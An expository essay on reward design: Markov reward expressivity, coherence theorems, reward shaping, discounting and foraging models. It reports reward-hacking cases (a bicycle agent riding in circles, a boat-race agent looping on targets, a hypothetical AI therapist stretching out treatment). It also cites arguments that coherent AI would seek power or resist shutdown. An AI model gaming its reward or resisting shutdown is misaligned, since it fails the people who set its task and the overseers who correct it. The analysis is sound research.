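|---|---|---|---|
| left | left | a + c | no |
| left | right | a + d | yes |
| right | left | b + c | yes |
| right | right | b + d | no |

The returns for the two matching pairs add up to a + b + c + d, and so do the returns for the two mismatched pairs. So no values of a, b, c and d can give both matching pairs higher returns than both mismatched pairs.

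This is a version of the exclusive-or task from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which an agent should take a different action in each of two states. Abel and colleagues show in the appendix that changing the discount factor or the transitions between states doesn't help. The goal is consistent, since it only ranks two trajectories above two others. But it breaks temporal γ-indifference, because the better glove to take from the second box depends on which one the robot took from the first. The problem goes away if the state also includes the glove in the robot's hand, since the reward can then depend on whether the second glove matches it.

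Another task that no Markov reward can express is always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies can be the optimal ones for some Markov reward exactly when it consists of every policy that sticks to a list of allowed actions for each state. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then so is going north in some places and east in others, even though the task forbids changing direction. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

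These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues tested 200 such tasks for each setting, in small environments that typically had four states and three actions. Each task was a set of acceptable policies, and an algorithm checked whether any Markov reward could make exactly those policies optimal. In nearly all settings, some tasks were impossible to express this way. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also proved that two environments can each have a reward function that expresses a task even though no single reward function expresses it in both.

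Goals with a constraint can fail for a different reason. Suppose a delivery company wants to earn as much as possible while keeping its average risk score at or below zero. Driving fast earns 10 with a risk score of 1, driving slowly earns 4 with a score of 0, and staying parked earns nothing with a score of −1. If the van drives all the time, driving slowly is better because driving fast breaks the limit. But if the van is parked half the time, driving fast for the other half earns 5 on average and stays within the limit, while driving slowly earns only 2. The preference has reversed, which breaks independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example to show that constrained goals don't always fit the reward hypothesis.

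Their other example is an agent penalised for variance in its return. It first receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random, and then chooses between a reward of 0 and 1. If the penalty is large enough, its best policy is to choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. An observer who looks only at the second step will see the agent's preference between 0 and 1 change from run to run. This reversal disappears if the description of the outcome includes the first reward.

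An agent's choices can also fit a ranking that no reward function can express, even a reward function that depends on the full history. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) considers an agent that treats some event as an unacceptable risk. The agent ranks any policy with no chance of the event above any policy with some chance of it. It ranks the safe policies by their expected utility and the unsafe ones by how likely the event is. This ranking is complete and has no cycles, but it breaks continuity, because a gamble with any chance of the event, however small, is worse than a safe outcome. The paper shows that goals like this can still have optimal policies. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) lists several other ways of specifying goals that can express more than a Markov reward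 can, including constraints, strict orders of priority and rules about what happens over time.

### What do coherence theorems show about advanced AI?

Some AI safety researchers have used theorems like these to predict how advanced AI will behave. They argue that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, which is one that is worse than another in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies, the argument goes, so they will act as if they maximise expected utility. Many of these researchers also argue that such agents would be dangerous, for example because they would seek power or resist being shut down.

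In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that no theorem establishes the first step. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't involve dominated strategies. The complete class theorem, also often cited, does, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

People have tried to fill the gap with informal arguments. Suppose an agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−, a slightly worse version of A. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, and end up with something worse than it started with. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it previously turned down. After giving up A, the agent would refuse A− and keep B. It can follow this rule without having complete preferences.

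But following this rule can make an agent look inconsistent. An agent that started with B might accept A−, while one that gave up A to get B would refuse it. Those choices are a reversal if the observer describes the state only by what the agent is holding, but not if the description also includes what the agent has turned down. An agent whose policy depends only on what it is holding couldn't follow the rule.

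Several commenters thought Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem was too narrow. One offered a simple theorem about an agent that will pay to move between possible worlds. If it pays to move from the first world to the second and from the second to the third, it must not also be willing to move from the third back to the first, or it could be led in a circle and lose money each time. Thornley accepted the theorem but pointed out that it rules out only cycles, and an agent without cycles may still not maximise expected utility. Another commenter complained that hardly anyone believes the strong claim that every advanced AI will be a perfect utility maximiser. Thornley answered that the target was the weaker claim that every agent that can't be represented as maximising expected utility would choose a dominated strategy in at least one situation.

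Thornley's objection to the theorems seems right, but it doesn't show that the pressure towards consistency is weak. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that such a pressure exists, against critics including the AI researcher Rohin Shah. An agent that makes choices that are worse by its own standards has a reason to change them, but it may never face the situations in which it would lose out, so the argument supports a tendency towards consistency rather than a guarantee.

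The toy theorem avoids this dispute because it doesn't involve trades or dominated strategies. But a commenter argued that it assumes most of what needs to be proved, since it starts with an agent that maximises a reward over final states. The theorem is informative only if we restrict what a system can count as maximising, and the commenter saw no argument that advanced AI systems would meet that restriction.

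Wentworth replied that the important restriction is the distance between an agent's actions and its goal. Any behaviour can be explained by supposing that the system cares about its own immediate actions, but that doesn't explain how a system carries out long-term plans. To steer the world towards a particular state far in the future, an agent has to make many earlier choices that fit together. Wentworth and Lorell compare this to an electric field. Charges in the right places can produce any field, but in the empty space away from the charges the field has to satisfy strict equations. Similarly, during a long stretch with no reward, an agent's choices have to be consistent with what it is trying to reach at the end.

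The commenter was not convinced, because an observer could still describe the distant future in some strange way that makes any system appear to be aiming for it. This objection is serious when nobody knows what an agent was trained to do, but less serious when a known reward function indicates which description to use.

Byrnes suggested setting aside the theorems and asking whether people are likely to build AI systems that care about the distant future. He also pointed out that an agent can care both about the future and about how it gets there. In his example, Bob wants to get out of debt eventually but also wants to always act with honour and integrity. Bob may turn down an easy but dishonourable way to pay off his debts, and an observer who looks only at his bank balance could mistake this for inconsistency.

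## What changes when reward is paid along the way?

The toy coherence theorem assumes that the agent receives no reward until the run ends. If the designer can also add any incremental reward during the run, every policy is optimal for some reward function. When all runs have the same length, one such function gives the agent 1 whenever it takes the action that the policy prescribes and 0 for any other action. The policy then receives the maximum possible reward at every step from every state, even if it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* calls the assumption of zero incremental reward "load-bearing" for this reason.

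Few designers would reward an agent for each action that matches a policy, since a designer who already knew the right action in every state wouldn't need to train an agent. They usually add a more limited incremental reward that follows a simple rule, such as a bonus for progress or a penalty for each step. How much inconsistency can this cause?

### A bonus for going straight

In the building that a commenter proposed in reply to the theorem, prize room A is worth 5, prize room B is worth 4, and γ is 1. Going straight leads to A from the front door and to B from the side door, and turning leads to the other room. The designer adds a bonus b for going straight, perhaps because turning wears out the robot's wheels.

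| Starting point | Return for ending in A | Return for ending in B |
|---|---|---|
| Front door | 5 + b | 4 |
| Side door | 5 | 4 + b |

From the front door the agent always goes to A. From the side door it goes to A if b is below 1 and to B if b is above 1, and the two rooms tie if b is exactly 1. With b at 3, the agent earns 8 by going to A from the front door and 7 by going to B from the side door. An observer who records only the rooms sees the agent's choice reverse, although the agent is maximising its return in both cases and neither room has changed in value.

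A single bonus can also produce a cycle. In the earlier building with five rooms, prize C is worth 10, A is worth 8 and B is worth 5. Suppose the designer adds a bonus of 6 for walking down the left aisle of the east room, which leads to B. In that room the agent now gets 11 for B and 10 for C, so it chooses B over C. It still chooses A over B in the west room and C over A in the north room.

### How far apart the reversed outcomes can be

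A small bonus can reverse only a close choice. Let X and Y be two final states with final rewards V(X) and V(Y), and suppose that the rewards along any path add up to something between 0 and b. At one state the agent goes to X when it could have gone to Y. If it collects p on the way to X and would have collected q on the best path to Y, then

V(X) + p ≥ V(Y) + q

so V(Y) − V(X) is at most p − q, which is at most b. At another state the agent goes to Y when it could have gone to X, and the same argument shows that V(X) − V(Y) is at most b. The two final rewards therefore differ by at most b. In the building with two doors they differ by 1, which is why the reversal needs a bonus of at least 1.

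The gap can be larger in a cycle. In each choice, the agent can reject a prize worth up to b more than the one it takes, so the best and worst prizes in a cycle of three can differ by up to 2b.

The b in this bound is the total over a whole run, so many small bonuses can have the same effect as one large one. A hundred steps with a bonus between 0 and 0.05 each can reverse a choice between final states that differ by 5. Discounting also weakens the bound, because it shrinks the final rewards more than the early bonuses. With γ at 0.9, a bonus of 1 on the first step can outweigh a difference of about 8 between final rewards that are 20 steps away.

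The theorem's approximate version has the same form. To an observer who knows only the final rewards, an agent that also collects path rewards looks like an imperfect maximiser that sometimes gives up as much as b in final reward.

The bound also lets an observer infer differences in reward from an agent's choices. If an agent reverses its choice between prizes worth 8 and 5, and the observer is confident that it maximises its return, then the rewards on different paths must differ by at least 3. Wentworth and Lorell draw a similar conclusion about incoherent systems in general. They argue that if such a system maximises anything, relatively short-range objectives must dominate.

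### Writing the history into the state

As the commenter noted, the reversal at the two doors disappears if the final state includes the route, which makes four final states instead of two. The same approach works for any incremental rewards, by including a running total in the state and giving the agent the whole amount at the end.

But the theorem then implies almost nothing about the building. The agent can reach "A by going straight" only from the front door and "A by turning" only from the side door, so it never faces the same choice twice. Each of the four possible policies is optimal for some values of the four final states. For instance, turning at both doors is optimal if the two final states reached by turning are worth more than the other two.

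The less the state records about the agent's path, the more of the theorem still applies. Suppose the building also has a garden door, and going straight from it leads to B, just as it does from the side door. If the state records only the room and whether the agent went straight, both doors offer the same pair of final states. An agent that goes to B from one door and to A from the other is inconsistent again, unless the two options tie. If the state also records which door the agent used, this inconsistency disappears too.

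One commenter asked whether the theorem could cover an agent that cares about the state at some intermediate time as well as the final one. Wentworth replied that it could, and that it extends to sparse rewards in general, as long as there are long stretches without reward. Suppose a run lasts 100 steps and the agent gets one reward for its state at step 50 and another for its state at step 100. Each possible state at step 50 has a total value, which is the reward there plus the best final reward still obtainable. The agent gets no reward before step 50, so the proof applies: if the agent reverses its choice between two possible step-50 states, their total values must be equal. The proof also applies to choices between final states made after step 50. It doesn't apply to choices between final states made before step 50, because the agent may accept a worse final state in exchange for a better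 reward at step 50. If every action can earn its own reward, there are no stretches without reward for the proof to apply to.

### Bonuses that pay for going in circles

Designers mostly add incremental rewards to speed up learning. An agent that receives reward only at a distant goal has to reach the goal by chance and then work out which of its earlier actions helped. Rewarding progress gives it feedback sooner. Researchers call this reward shaping, and early attempts showed how it can go wrong.

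In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of the circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

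*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides, illustrates the problem with a row of four positions with a goal at the end. Each move gets a reward of −1, except the move into the goal, which gets 100. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward gets 2 and a move back still gets −1. The agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so without discounting or a time limit, it can get more reward by moving back and forth forever than by reaching the goal.

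Discounting limits the total reward from the loop. With γ at 0.99, an agent in the third position gets about 51 by shuttling forever and 101 by going to the goal, so it goes to the goal. With γ at 0.999, it gets about 501 by shuttling and about 102 by going to the goal, so it shuttles. With a deadline and no discounting, the agent shuttles until it has just enough moves left to reach the goal and then goes there, so an observer who records only final states would see nothing unusual.

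Paying each bonus only once prevents loops of this kind, but it isn't enough to keep the agent's preferences the same. The bonus for going straight, for example, is paid once and still causes a reversal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which examines reward functions written by language models, makes the same point about one-time bonuses for reaching a milestone. It describes repeated bonuses as worse because they can favour longer runs.

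### Which added rewards are harmless?

The obvious fix for the bicycle is to subtract as much reward for moving back as the designer adds for moving forward. In Klassen's row, a move forward then gives −1 + 3 = 2 and a move back gives −1 − 3 = −4. Moving forward and then back gives a total of −2, the same as before the designer added anything.

Without discounting, the general rule is that the added rewards must sum to zero around every loop, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain. The total along a path then depends only on where the path starts and ends, like the change in altitude on a walk. This means that we can give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and write the added reward for each move as the difference between two potentials. (Statisticians can split a set of choices in a similar way, into a part that fits a ranking and a part that cycles.)

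Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the version that also works with discounting. For a move from s to s′, the added reward is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential-based shaping. To see why it is harmless, consider a run of three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

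Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so over a run of N steps the sum telescopes to γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀). The agent can't affect Φ(s₀), because it has already started there. If every terminal state has a potential of zero, the first term is zero, and shaping adds the same amount, −Φ(s₀), to the return of every policy from that starting state.

The bonus for going straight can't have this form. An agent coming from the front door gets b more for entering A than for entering B, which requires γΦ(A) − γΦ(B) = b. An agent coming from the side door gets b more for entering B than for entering A, which requires γΦ(B) − γΦ(A) = b. Adding the two equations gives 2b = 0, so both can hold only if the bonus is zero.

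### Why the last state needs a potential of zero

The original theorem left the potential of terminal states open, and Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that nonzero values there can change which choice is best for the agent. In his example, an agent can end the run in one of two states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The agent's current state has a potential of zero, so with shaping it gets 1,000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. It therefore picks the first state, which has the lower original reward, whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Setting both terminal potentials to zero restores the original rewards of 0 and 100.

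Setting these potentials to zero cancels whatever the agent has gained or lost from shaping on the way. If the potential rises towards the end, the agent collects a bonus at each step and loses those bonuses on the last one. Grześ points out that a run can also end because time is up, and the state where it stops must then have a potential of zero for that run. A nonzero potential there matters less if the time limit is long and γ is below 1. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, a navigation study, uses a limit of 324 steps and a γ of 0.99, so the leftover shaping term is less than 4% of the largest potential.

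A wrong terminal potential can change an agent's goal without making its choices inconsistent. In the building with two doors, a potential of 2 for room B and 0 for room A makes B worth 6 when γ is 1. The agent then goes to B from both doors. If all runs have the same length, the leftover term depends only on the final state, so it acts as an extra terminal reward and the coherence theorem still applies.

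Potential-based shaping can reward an agent for going round a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) corrects the common claim that it never does. Suppose an agent is in a state with a potential of −10, next to a goal with a potential of zero, and γ is 0.9. Each step of standing still earns 0.9 × (−10) + 10 = 1, so standing still forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. But stepping into the goal earns the same 10 at once, so shaping gives the agent no reason to wait.

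### What the guarantee covers

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the MDP, any change other than adding a potential-based reward or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a suboptimal policy optimal. A designer who does know the MDP can make some other changes without altering which policy is optimal. For example, a bonus of 0.5 for going straight is not potential-based, but the agent still goes to A from both doors.

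Even that bonus reverses the ranking of some worse policies. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start at either door. A policy that always turns earns 4.5 on average, while one that goes straight except for turning one time in ten at the front door earns 4.45. The bonus leaves the first policy's average at 4.5 but raises the second's to about 4.93.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves that two reward functions always produce a reversal of this kind, ranking at least one pair of policies in opposite orders, unless they rank all policies identically. This holds when policies that act at random are included and neither function treats all policies as equally good. The reversal doesn't matter to an agent that always finds the best policy, but it could matter to one that stops learning early.

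Potential-based shaping keeps the whole ranking of policies from a given starting state. As Klassen notes, it subtracts Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, whether or not the agent acts optimally afterwards. The differences between action values stay the same, so an observer would infer the same preferences from an optimal agent's choices and couldn't tell whether the designer used shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) shows more generally that even a policy that takes each optimal action with some probability reveals the reward function only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal.

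Shaping may nevertheless change how an agent behaves while it is still learning. In the mazes of *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), stepping into lava ends the run, as reaching the goal does. One of the potentials is minus the straight-line distance to the goal, scaled so that it starts at −1. Halfway to the goal, the best step forward earns at most 0.12 from shaping, while a step into lava earns 0.5 because the potential jumps from −0.5 to zero. The shaping rewards add up to the same total whether the run ends in lava or at the goal, so an optimal agent still avoids the lava. But the 0.5 could mislead an agent that has not yet learned how much shaping reward lies ahead.

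### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

The value function is an especially useful potential. If Φ(s) is the optimal value of each state s, the shaped value of every state is zero, as Klassen points out, and the agent only needs to look one step ahead. Rewarding the agent for being in a valuable state, rather than for changes in value, has very different results, even when the reward is small.

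*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) demonstrates this with three states. The agent earns 0 in the "common state", −1 in the "instrumental goal" and a large reward M in the "terminal goal". It can try to move on or stay. From the common state, it reaches the instrumental goal with a small probability ε each time it tries to move. From there, a move always leads to the terminal goal, which sends the agent back to the common state. The designer wants the highest average reward per step over an endless run.

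The best policy is to keep moving. With M at 20 and ε at 1/15, the agent spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one in each of the other two states, so it averages a reward of (−1 + 20)/17, or about 1.12, per step. The worst policy is to go to the instrumental goal and stay there, which averages −1.

Now suppose that the designer mistakenly rewards the instrumental goal with M/20, which is 1, instead of −1. Marklund and colleagues use this reward to show how a small error can trap the agent. Whether it does depends on ε:

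| Chance of leaving the common state | True average if the agent keeps moving | Mistaken average if it keeps moving | Mistaken average if it stays at the instrumental goal | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/15 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1 | keeps moving |
| 1/30 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1 | stays, for a true average of −1 |

The agent stays whenever ε is below 1/19. The terminal goal still earns 20 times as much as the instrumental goal, but after reaching it the agent must wait a long time before it can earn anything again. The agent moves on to the terminal goal in one version and stays in the other, although the rewards and the two available actions are the same. This reversal disappears if the wait is described as part of the outcome.

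Marklund and colleagues prove a more general result about mistaken rewards that mix the true reward with the value function. However small the value function's share of the mix, the agent gets the worst possible average if M is large enough and ε is small enough. For a share of 10%, an M above 900 and an ε below 1/30 are enough.

Such a mixture can arise when a system learns a reward function from human choices. In a standard method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the system assumes they choose the clip with more reward. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. If neither clip reaches the treasure, the method assumes people are indifferent, but people would probably choose the clip where the robot gets closer.

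If people choose this way and each clip is a single step, the learned reward can equal the value function, apart from a constant. Marklund and colleagues prove this for unlimited data, if the comparisons connect all the states. In the version with M = 20 and ε = 1/15, the learned rewards would be about 0 for the common state, 16.8 for the instrumental goal and 18.9 for the terminal goal. The agent would receive 16.8 per step by staying at the instrumental goal and about 2.1 by moving on. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

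Similar behaviour has occurred in video games. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that learned the game *Montezuma's Revenge* from such comparisons. It had to climb a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed at the top rung because the learned reward function rewarded it for being close to success. In a boat race, the designers rewarded the agent for hitting targets along the course, and it drove in circles hitting the same ones. These cases fit the explanation but don't test the theorem, which covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues also expect their definition of a mixture to be too strict for real environments.

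They suggest that the problem is most likely where an agent can't often return to high-reward states but can easily remain in a state valuable only as a step towards them. One of their hypothetical cases is an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. Therapists often ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute, and then for longer periods. If the learned reward function rewards each short success, and a cured patient no longer needs the therapist, the AI could get more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

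Van Roy describes another way to learn from the same comparisons, which scores each clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the state where it ends. The system learns the reward and value functions separately, so a preference for getting closer to the treasure doesn't have to make closeness itself rewarding. Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate the two perfectly, and in their example a small amount of value left in the learned reward is enough to trap the agent.

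## How do shortcuts and future options change what the agent picks?

An agent rewarded only for prizes can still choose in a cycle if it discounts later rewards and some prizes are closer than others. This can also happen in a task that continues after each pick, because the agent could have used the time spent on one pick to get something else.

### A door that creates a cycle

Suppose prize A pays 10, B pays 9 and C pays 8, and the run ends when the agent picks up a prize. Each of three starting points offers a different pair of prizes, and every prize is four steps away. With γ at 0.9, the four-step delay multiplies each reward by 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. A is worth 6.56, B 5.90 and C 5.25, so the agent's choices fit the ranking A, B, C.

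A builder now opens a door that offers A and C next to the starting point. C is then one step away, so it is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is more than A.

| Starting point | Return from the first prize | Return from the second prize | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 6.56 | 5.90 | A |
| B or C | 5.90 | 5.25 | B |
| A or C, before the door opens | 6.56 | 5.25 | A |
| A or C, with a one-step route to C | 6.56 | 7.20 | C |
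| A or C, with one-step routes to both | 9.00 | 7.20 | A |

Once the door is open, the agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. Adding a second door, so that A is also one step away, removes the cycle. The rewards are the same throughout, and the agent maximises its return every time.

The shortcut has to save enough steps to change the agent's choice. If C were two steps away, it would be worth 6.48 and A would narrowly win. In general, a route that is s steps shorter can reverse a choice only if the larger prize is less than (1/γ)ˢ times the smaller one. With γ at 0.9, saving three steps can make up for a prize up to 1.37 times as large. With γ at 0.99, the agent would choose C only if it were at least 23 steps nearer than A.

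The discount factor can be thought of as a risk of interruption. An agent with γ at 0.9 behaves like one that doesn't discount but has a 10% chance, at every step, of being stopped before it gets that step's reward. In front of the open door, the agent is then choosing between a 90% chance of 8 and a 66% chance of 10.

The cycle disappears if the observer counts the delay as part of the outcome. The agent ranks "C after one step" first, then "A after four steps", "B after four steps" and "C after four steps". With this description, the observer can also predict that the agent will go back to A if the builder moves A one step closer, because A's discounted value will be 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

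### The same cycle with a cost per step

Discounting isn't necessary. Suppose γ is 1 but each step costs c. A prize four steps away is worth its reward minus 4c, so at equal distances the agent still prefers A to B and B to C. With the door open, it chooses C over A if

8 − c > 10 − 4c

which holds when c is more than two thirds. With c at 0.5, A is worth 8 and C is worth 7.5, so there is no cycle. With c at 1, A is worth 6 and C is worth 7, and the cycle is back.

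A step cost is an incremental reward, like the bonus for going straight, but it seems more harmless because it is the same for every step and favours no prize. In Brown and Young's mazes, the step cost was a tenth of the reward for reaching the goal. If A's reward is 10, that ratio gives c = 1, which is more than enough to produce the cycle.

### When a shortcut changes only what is reachable

Doors have no such effect in the setting of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, where every run ends at a fixed time and only the final state earns a reward. Suppose each run lasts ten steps. The agent can reach C through the door in one step or walk to A in four, but either way it gets its reward at step ten. Discounting therefore shrinks C's reward of 8 and A's reward of 10 by the same factor, so the agent chooses A whether or not the door is open.

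The door can still affect what the agent picks if time is short. If each run lasts three steps, the agent can't reach A, and it can reach C only through the door. It will take C, but this doesn't show that it prefers C to A, because A wasn't available.

A designer who doesn't want the layout to affect which prize an agent chooses could therefore fix the length of the run and give the reward only at the end, with no penalty for steps. But the agent would then have no reason to hurry, because any route that reaches the prize in time is optimal, including one with detours.

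### How many extra steps is a prize worth?

Most training setups do reward speed, so it would be useful to have a test of consistency that allows for distance. Richard Ngo proposed one in the discussion of *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (dx26, 2024). It applies to a part of an MDP in which the agent gets no reward until it leaves, and it asks three questions about the places where the agent leaves:

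- Does the agent always take the shortest path to the one it goes to?
- For each pair, is there a number k such that the agent always goes to one unless the other is at least k steps closer?
- Do the answers for all the pairs fit together into a ranking?

An observer can work backwards from each exit, as when computing a value function, to record which exits are reachable from each state and in how many steps. Ngo expected a practical measure to tolerate a few contradictions. He also pointed out that an agent that leaves by many exits isn't necessarily incoherent, because several may be almost equally good.

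For the three prizes, we can calculate k exactly. The agent prefers A at a distance of a steps to B at a distance of b steps if 10γᵃ is greater than 9γᵇ. Taking logarithms gives

a − b < ln(10/9) / ln(1/γ)

so only the difference between the two distances matters. With γ at 0.9, the right-hand side is exactly 1. The agent is indifferent between A and a B that is one step closer.

| Preference | Ratio of rewards | Extra steps it is worth |
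|---|---|---|
| A over B | 10/9 | 1.00 |
| B over C | 9/8 | 1.12 |
| A over C | 10/8 | 2.12 |

The first two numbers of steps in the table add up to the third. This is true for any three prizes, because the ratios multiply (10/9 × 9/8 = 10/8), so their logarithms add. The door creates a cycle because it puts C three steps closer than A, and getting A instead of C is worth only 2.12 extra steps.

Adding up is a stricter requirement than the one in Ngo's third question, which is only that the preferences form a ranking. An agent might walk one extra step, but not two, to get A instead of B or B instead of C, yet walk four extra steps to get A instead of C. These preferences fit the ranking A, B, C, so the agent meets Ngo's requirement. But suppose A is eight steps away, B is six and C is four, and the agent is offered two at a time. It chooses A over C because it will walk four extra steps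 for A. It chooses C over B and B over A because in each case the option it prefers is two steps further away, which is too far. This cycle remains when the delay counts as part of the outcome, so neither a discount factor nor a step cost can explain it.

Real agents move in whole steps, so the numbers of extra steps they will walk for different options may not add up exactly. If A is worth 1.6 extra steps over B, and B is worth 1.6 over C, then A is worth 3.2 over C. The agent will walk one extra step to get A instead of B, one to get B instead of C, and three to get A instead of C. Rounding can therefore explain a discrepancy of one step, but not a larger one like the two steps in the example above.

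A constant step cost also makes the trade-offs between prizes add up. With c and γ both at 1, A is worth one extra step over B, B is worth one over C, and A is worth two over C. For every discount factor, there is a step cost that, with suitably adjusted rewards, leads to exactly the same choices among prizes at known distances. The observer therefore has to introduce chance to tell discounting from a step cost. Suppose the agent can either reach A in four steps or take a gamble that reaches A in one step or seven, with equal probability. Both options take four steps on average, so an agent with a step cost is indifferent. An agent with γ at 0.9 prefers the gamble, which is worth 6.89, compared with 6.56 for the certain four steps.

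The test assumes that delay reduces the value of a reward or that extra steps are penalized. Otherwise, the agent can take a roundabout route without being inconsistent. It may also have a good reason to take a longer path if there are bonuses along the way. Finally, k, the number of extra steps that A is worth, is fixed only because each step of delay shrinks a reward by the same proportion. Under hyperbolic discounting, k depends on how far away both prizes are.

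### An agent that never found the door

A trained agent might keep choosing A after the door opens, perhaps because it doesn't know about the door. To an observer with a map, it seems willing to walk three extra steps to get A instead of C. If it won't walk three extra steps for A elsewhere in the building, its choices reverse even when the description of each option includes distance.

This is quite likely if the agent learned to fetch A before the door opened. If its training has finished, it can't learn about the door. If it is still learning, it can learn about the door only by trying it by chance. Suppose it takes a random action on 5% of steps and has four possible actions at the starting point. It will then go through the door by accident in about one run in 80, and a single visit may change its estimate of the door's value only slightly.

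The observer can check this by removing A and offering C alone. If the agent takes the four-step route to C, it either doesn't know about the door or hasn't learned the value of using it, and its choice of A is weak evidence of how it would rank A against a nearby C. If it uses the door when C is alone but still chooses A when both are available, ignorance is a much weaker explanation. The observer can also start some training runs just inside the door. If the agent soon switches to C, it was probably missing information. This training changes the agent, so it is better to do this check last.

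The observer's map could also be wrong. Suppose the door opens on only half of the agent's attempts. Trying until it opens is worth 6.55, slightly less than the 6.56 from walking to A. An agent that learned this from experience is right to ignore the door, but an observer who assumes the door always works will wrongly count that choice as a mistake.

Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007), in *Do we expect natural selection to produce rational behaviour?*, suggest the same two explanations for animals that seem to choose badly. The animal may be following a rule that works well where its species evolved but badly in a laboratory, or the researchers may be wrong about the best choice because their model of the situation is too simple.

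### What else could the agent do with the time?

So far, each run has ended with the first prize, but many tasks continue after it. In those tasks, an agent that spends time on one thing also gives up whatever it could have collected in that time. Biologists have studied this problem in foraging animals for decades. According to *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making*, a common assumption in optimal foraging theory is that animals maximise their rate of reward, meaning their long-run average reward per unit of time.

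In the simplest version, the agent considers one offer at a time. In an exercise from MIT OpenCourseWare, job offers arrive at random, each with a benefit b and a duration T. Let g be the best average income per unit of time the worker can achieve in the long run. The optimal rule is to accept an offer if b/T is at least g. Equivalently, the worker can subtract g from the benefit for each unit of time the job takes, and accept if the result, b − gT, is not negative.

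This charge works like the step cost c, except that the environment, rather than the designer, sets it. Suppose one job pays 20 and takes 20 days, while another pays 10 and takes 5. The long job is better when 20 − 20g is greater than 10 − 5g, which means g is below two thirds. A worker in a poor region should therefore choose the long job and a worker in a rich region the short one, so an observer who compares the two regions will see a reversal.

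Within one region, the worker's choices are consistent. New offers don't depend on the old ones, so g, the value of time, is the same for every choice, and the worker can rank all possible jobs by b − gT. A cycle can occur only if g changes from one choice to the next.

### Why a forager can choose in a cycle

The reward an agent gives up by spending time on one option changes if the options available now help predict which will be available soon. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston show in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) that, in this case, an animal that maximises its rate of food gain can make cyclic choices.

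The model has three kinds of food, A, B and C. Each has an energy content and a handling time (how long it takes to eat, during which the animal can do nothing else). Each also has a probability of disappearing in the next unit of time if it is present, and a probability of reappearing if it is absent. The foods come and go independently of each other and of what the animal eats. An animal that declines everything on offer waits one unit of time and looks again.

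In one of their examples, A contains 20 units of energy, takes 20 units of time to eat, disappears with probability 0.5 and reappears with probability 0.001. Suppose we keep these values for A, and give B and C values that make the arithmetic easy:

| Food | Energy | Handling time | Energy per unit of time | Chance of disappearing | Chance of reappearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
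| B | 10 | 5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| C | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

A is a large meal that takes a long time to eat. B is smaller but quicker to eat. Both usually disappear within a couple of units of time. C comes in small bites, but once it appears, it tends to stay for about 100 units.

When only A and B are present, the animal should eat A. If it eats B instead, it gets 10 units of energy in 5 units of time, but by then A has only about a 3% chance of still being there. The animal will probably find nothing for the next 15 units of time, so by starting with B it gets little more than 10 units of energy in the time it could have gotten 20 from A.

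When only B and C are present, the agent should eat B, because over 5 units of time B provides 10 units of energy and C provides at most 7.5. C will very likely still be there afterwards.

When only A and C are present, the agent should eat C. During the 20 units of time that A would take, C is present for about 18 on average and provides about 27 units of energy, compared with 20 from A.

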